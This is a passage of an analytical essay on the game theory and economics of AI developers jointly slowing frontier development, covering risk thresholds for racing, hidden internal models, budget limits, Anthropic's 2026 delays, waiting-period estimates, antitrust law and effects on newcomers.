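Racing adds 10 percentage points to each company's growth. If the risk is below 10% a year, that gain outweighs it, and either company would abandon a joint slowdown.

When the risk is between 10% and 30%, both companies would be better off if both paced, but each will pace only if it expects the other to. If a company is sure that its rival will race, it races too, because slowing to half speed would reduce its growth by 30 percentage points and leave it behind. Above 30%, avoiding the danger for even a short time is worth losing some of a lead, so racing all the time no longer makes sense.

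The companies in this model ignore harm to other people, so they could rationally run a 9% yearly risk of a disaster that also killed or ruined many others. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would be more willing to slow down if they took such losses into account.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed in this example, the boundaries would fall from 10% and 30% to 5% and 15%. Companies would give up less growth by staying within the threshold.

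Pacing is harder to begin once capabilities are far ahead of safety, because the companies would have to wait a long time without growth while existing models continue to pose a risk. In the example, suppose the risk is 20% a year and the companies value next year's profits about 22% less than this year's. Two companies that are level would stop and wait for safety to catch up only if that would take less than about two years. Otherwise they would race, even though they would have chosen pacing if they had started at the threshold.

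When one company is ahead, pacing works only if the leader slows down and lets the follower catch up. This is risky for the leader because the follower may then keep racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down, lets its rival draw level and then has to race after all earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but a profit-maximising company would still not slow down if it knew its rival would keep racing.

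### Models that rivals cannot see

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how far they have got. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between when a company develops a capability and when it deploys it, which is when rivals can first see it. During that delay, the company can race while pretending to pace itself. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing, the company has a lead that the rival cannot close.

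Suppose the risk in the example above is 12% a year. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, pacing can last only if companies deploy new capabilities within about eight months of developing them. If they can hide their progress for longer, the profits from cheating exceed the benefit of staying safe. At a 20% risk, pacing could last even if companies took more than three and a half years to deploy, because both have more to lose from a race.

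A developer may therefore gain by letting outsiders see its unreleased models, because its rivals would have less reason to suspect it of cheating. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier developer admit independent evaluators with access much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Evaluators would have to report soon enough for rivals to respond, and developers would have to trust them with secrets worth billions of dollars.

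This also complicates the case for holding models back. Withholding a dangerous model from the public makes misuse less likely, but if its developer keeps using it for research, rivals may suspect that the developer is pulling ahead and speed up their own work.

### If one company is short of money

Development costs nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so neither company can run out of money. Adding a limited budget would change the result in several ways, some of which favour pacing.

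Most directly, slowing down would save money. Suppose a developer has $30 billion in cash and burns $20 billion a year, so its cash will last 18 months. If its rivals also slow down and it can postpone $15 billion a year of training compute, its cash will last six years. Such a developer has good reason to want a joint slowdown. But if it has already committed to pay for the compute, it saves nothing and its cash still lasts only 18 months. A long pause might then bankrupt it before a richer rival had any difficulty.

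A developer that is running out of money also cares more about this year's profits than about profits several years away. In the example with a 12% risk, raising the rate at which companies discount future profits from 25% to 50% a year shortens the longest delay at which pacing still holds from eight months to three. Money troubles therefore make cheating more tempting even if the danger has not changed.

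Finally, an agreement to slow down depends on the threat that everyone will race if one company cheats. A developer that cannot afford to race cannot make that threat believable, so a richer rival could break the agreement without expecting much of a response from it. The poorer developer might therefore refuse to slow down, or try to raise enough money to make its threat believable.

The spending race therefore makes slowing down alone more dangerous for a company that needs revenue, but it makes a joint slowdown more attractive, provided the company can reduce its compute bills.

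### Models that Anthropic held back in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing it generally, because the model was good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treated the model as evidence that AI's cyber risks were real.

Holding Mythos back probably cost Anthropic a modest amount of revenue, because it already had more customers than it could serve. To sell Mythos, it would have had to divert much of the compute from customers using its other models. If Mythos had taken up 10% of the compute serving customers and earned 25% more per chip than the models it displaced, selling it would have added about 2.5% to Anthropic's revenue, or $290 million in the second quarter. Anthropic could still use Mythos for its own research. Holding the model back would have cost more if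 Anthropic had had spare chips, or if a rival had started selling an equally good model.

In November, Amodei announced several further measures. Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. According to a reader's comment under the post, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

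Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The delay is consistent with that claim, though Anthropic could afford it more easily than OpenAI could have.

### A delay of six weeks or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is low because Anthropic's staff can still improve their methods and run experiments while they wait to start the large training run.

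Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the low estimate, since a model released six weeks late can lose customers for six weeks even if the research is only a few days behind. The low estimate also suggests that Anthropic could make up most of the lost time, which would limit the commercial cost.

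The 14-day wait could have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, because it would apply to every new model. Amodei also proposed a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, while Lifland looked at earlier milestones.

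| Waiting period | Fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The estimates come from the same underlying model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They also assume that the wait continues the whole time AI is taking over AI research. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the longest delay is much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

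A measure that puts a developer only slightly behind is therefore likely to slow progress only a little. Stopping all capabilities research for six weeks would postpone dangerous models by much more than three days, but it would also leave Anthropic further behind its rivals. Amodei therefore wants the stronger measures to apply to all developers.

### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

After Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all voiced support for pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also discusses OpenAI's wish to pace. Such statements help if each company will slow down only when it expects the others to, but they carry a legal risk.

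On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down AI. The Associated Press reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers cited the company leaders' public support for a slowdown as evidence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

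American law allows a company to slow down on its own, even if it hopes others will follow, but forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. The subscribers therefore have to show an agreement, and it is not enough that several executives expressed similar opinions.

A good motive might not protect the companies under antitrust law if they did agree. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap, unsafe designs. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI developers could argue that they were agreeing on a safety standard, which courts treat more leniently. That argument would be stronger for a shared test than for a shared release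 date.

The release game shows why a court might be suspicious of an agreement to slow releases. When a release costs 0.6% of the market's yearly revenue, competing developers each release four models a year. A cartel that maximised only their combined profit would have each release three, while a planner who also counted the benefits to customers would choose six to twelve. Developers can therefore profit from a slowdown that has nothing to do with safety, while their customers wait longer for better models. But the game leaves out any harm a model might do, so it can't show whether a slowdown to prevent a disaster would be worthwhile.

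A law would avoid most of this difficulty, because rivals can obey it without making an agreement. The Supreme Court also held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that companies may lobby together for a law that restricts competition. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. His November essay proposed legislation that would let the government block a dangerous model's release, training or internal use.

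American law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. He thinks careful development can make the risks very small, and says little about needing an international agreement to do this. Lifland disagrees and argues that making superintelligence safe will probably require many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, the American lead is much too short, and the United States and China would have to slow down together.

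### Whom a slowdown would protect

Critics suspect that pacing would mainly protect the companies already at the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could preserve established companies' profits. Horowitz's firm, a16z, invests in AI start-ups, so he has an interest in the outcome. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios expected new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules "to lock in its own dominance" (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

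Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This lends some support to his critics, because a slowdown that preserves everyone's commercial position also preserves the leaders' advantage over newcomers.

Rules can protect large companies by being expensive to follow. If testing and evaluators cost every developer $100 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.15% of its revenue at its third-quarter pace, while a newcomer with $1 billion in revenue would pay 10%. Investors might then decide not to fund the newcomer. The government could reduce this effect by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

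Slowing down together seems to bring the developers little direct profit. In the release game, going from four releases each to three saves the two developers 1.2% of the market's yearly revenue, or a combined $1.3 billion or so for companies the size of OpenAI and Anthropic. They would lose part of this saving as some customers moved to other models. Companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year seem unlikely to support pacing mainly for this saving. Keeping new competitors out for several years could be worth much more to them.

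Whether established companies gain depends on which developers have to slow down. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model shrank from about nine months of progress in early 2024 to about four and a half in the spring of 2026. If every closed developer paused for about four months while open-weight developers continued at the frontier's usual pace, the gap would almost disappear. Under the paper's formula, open-weight models and other alternatives would then hold 39% of the market instead of 19%, and the closed developers would lose about a quarter of their combined share.

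If a pause applied only to the leaders, they would therefore lose many customers. A rule that also stopped the developers behind them from catching up would protect the leaders' profits much better. It might also be safer, because a follower could release a model with dangerous capabilities for anyone to download. Restricting followers can serve both public safety and the leaders' interests, so the fact that Anthropic would benefit from such a rule doesn't settle whether it is a good one.
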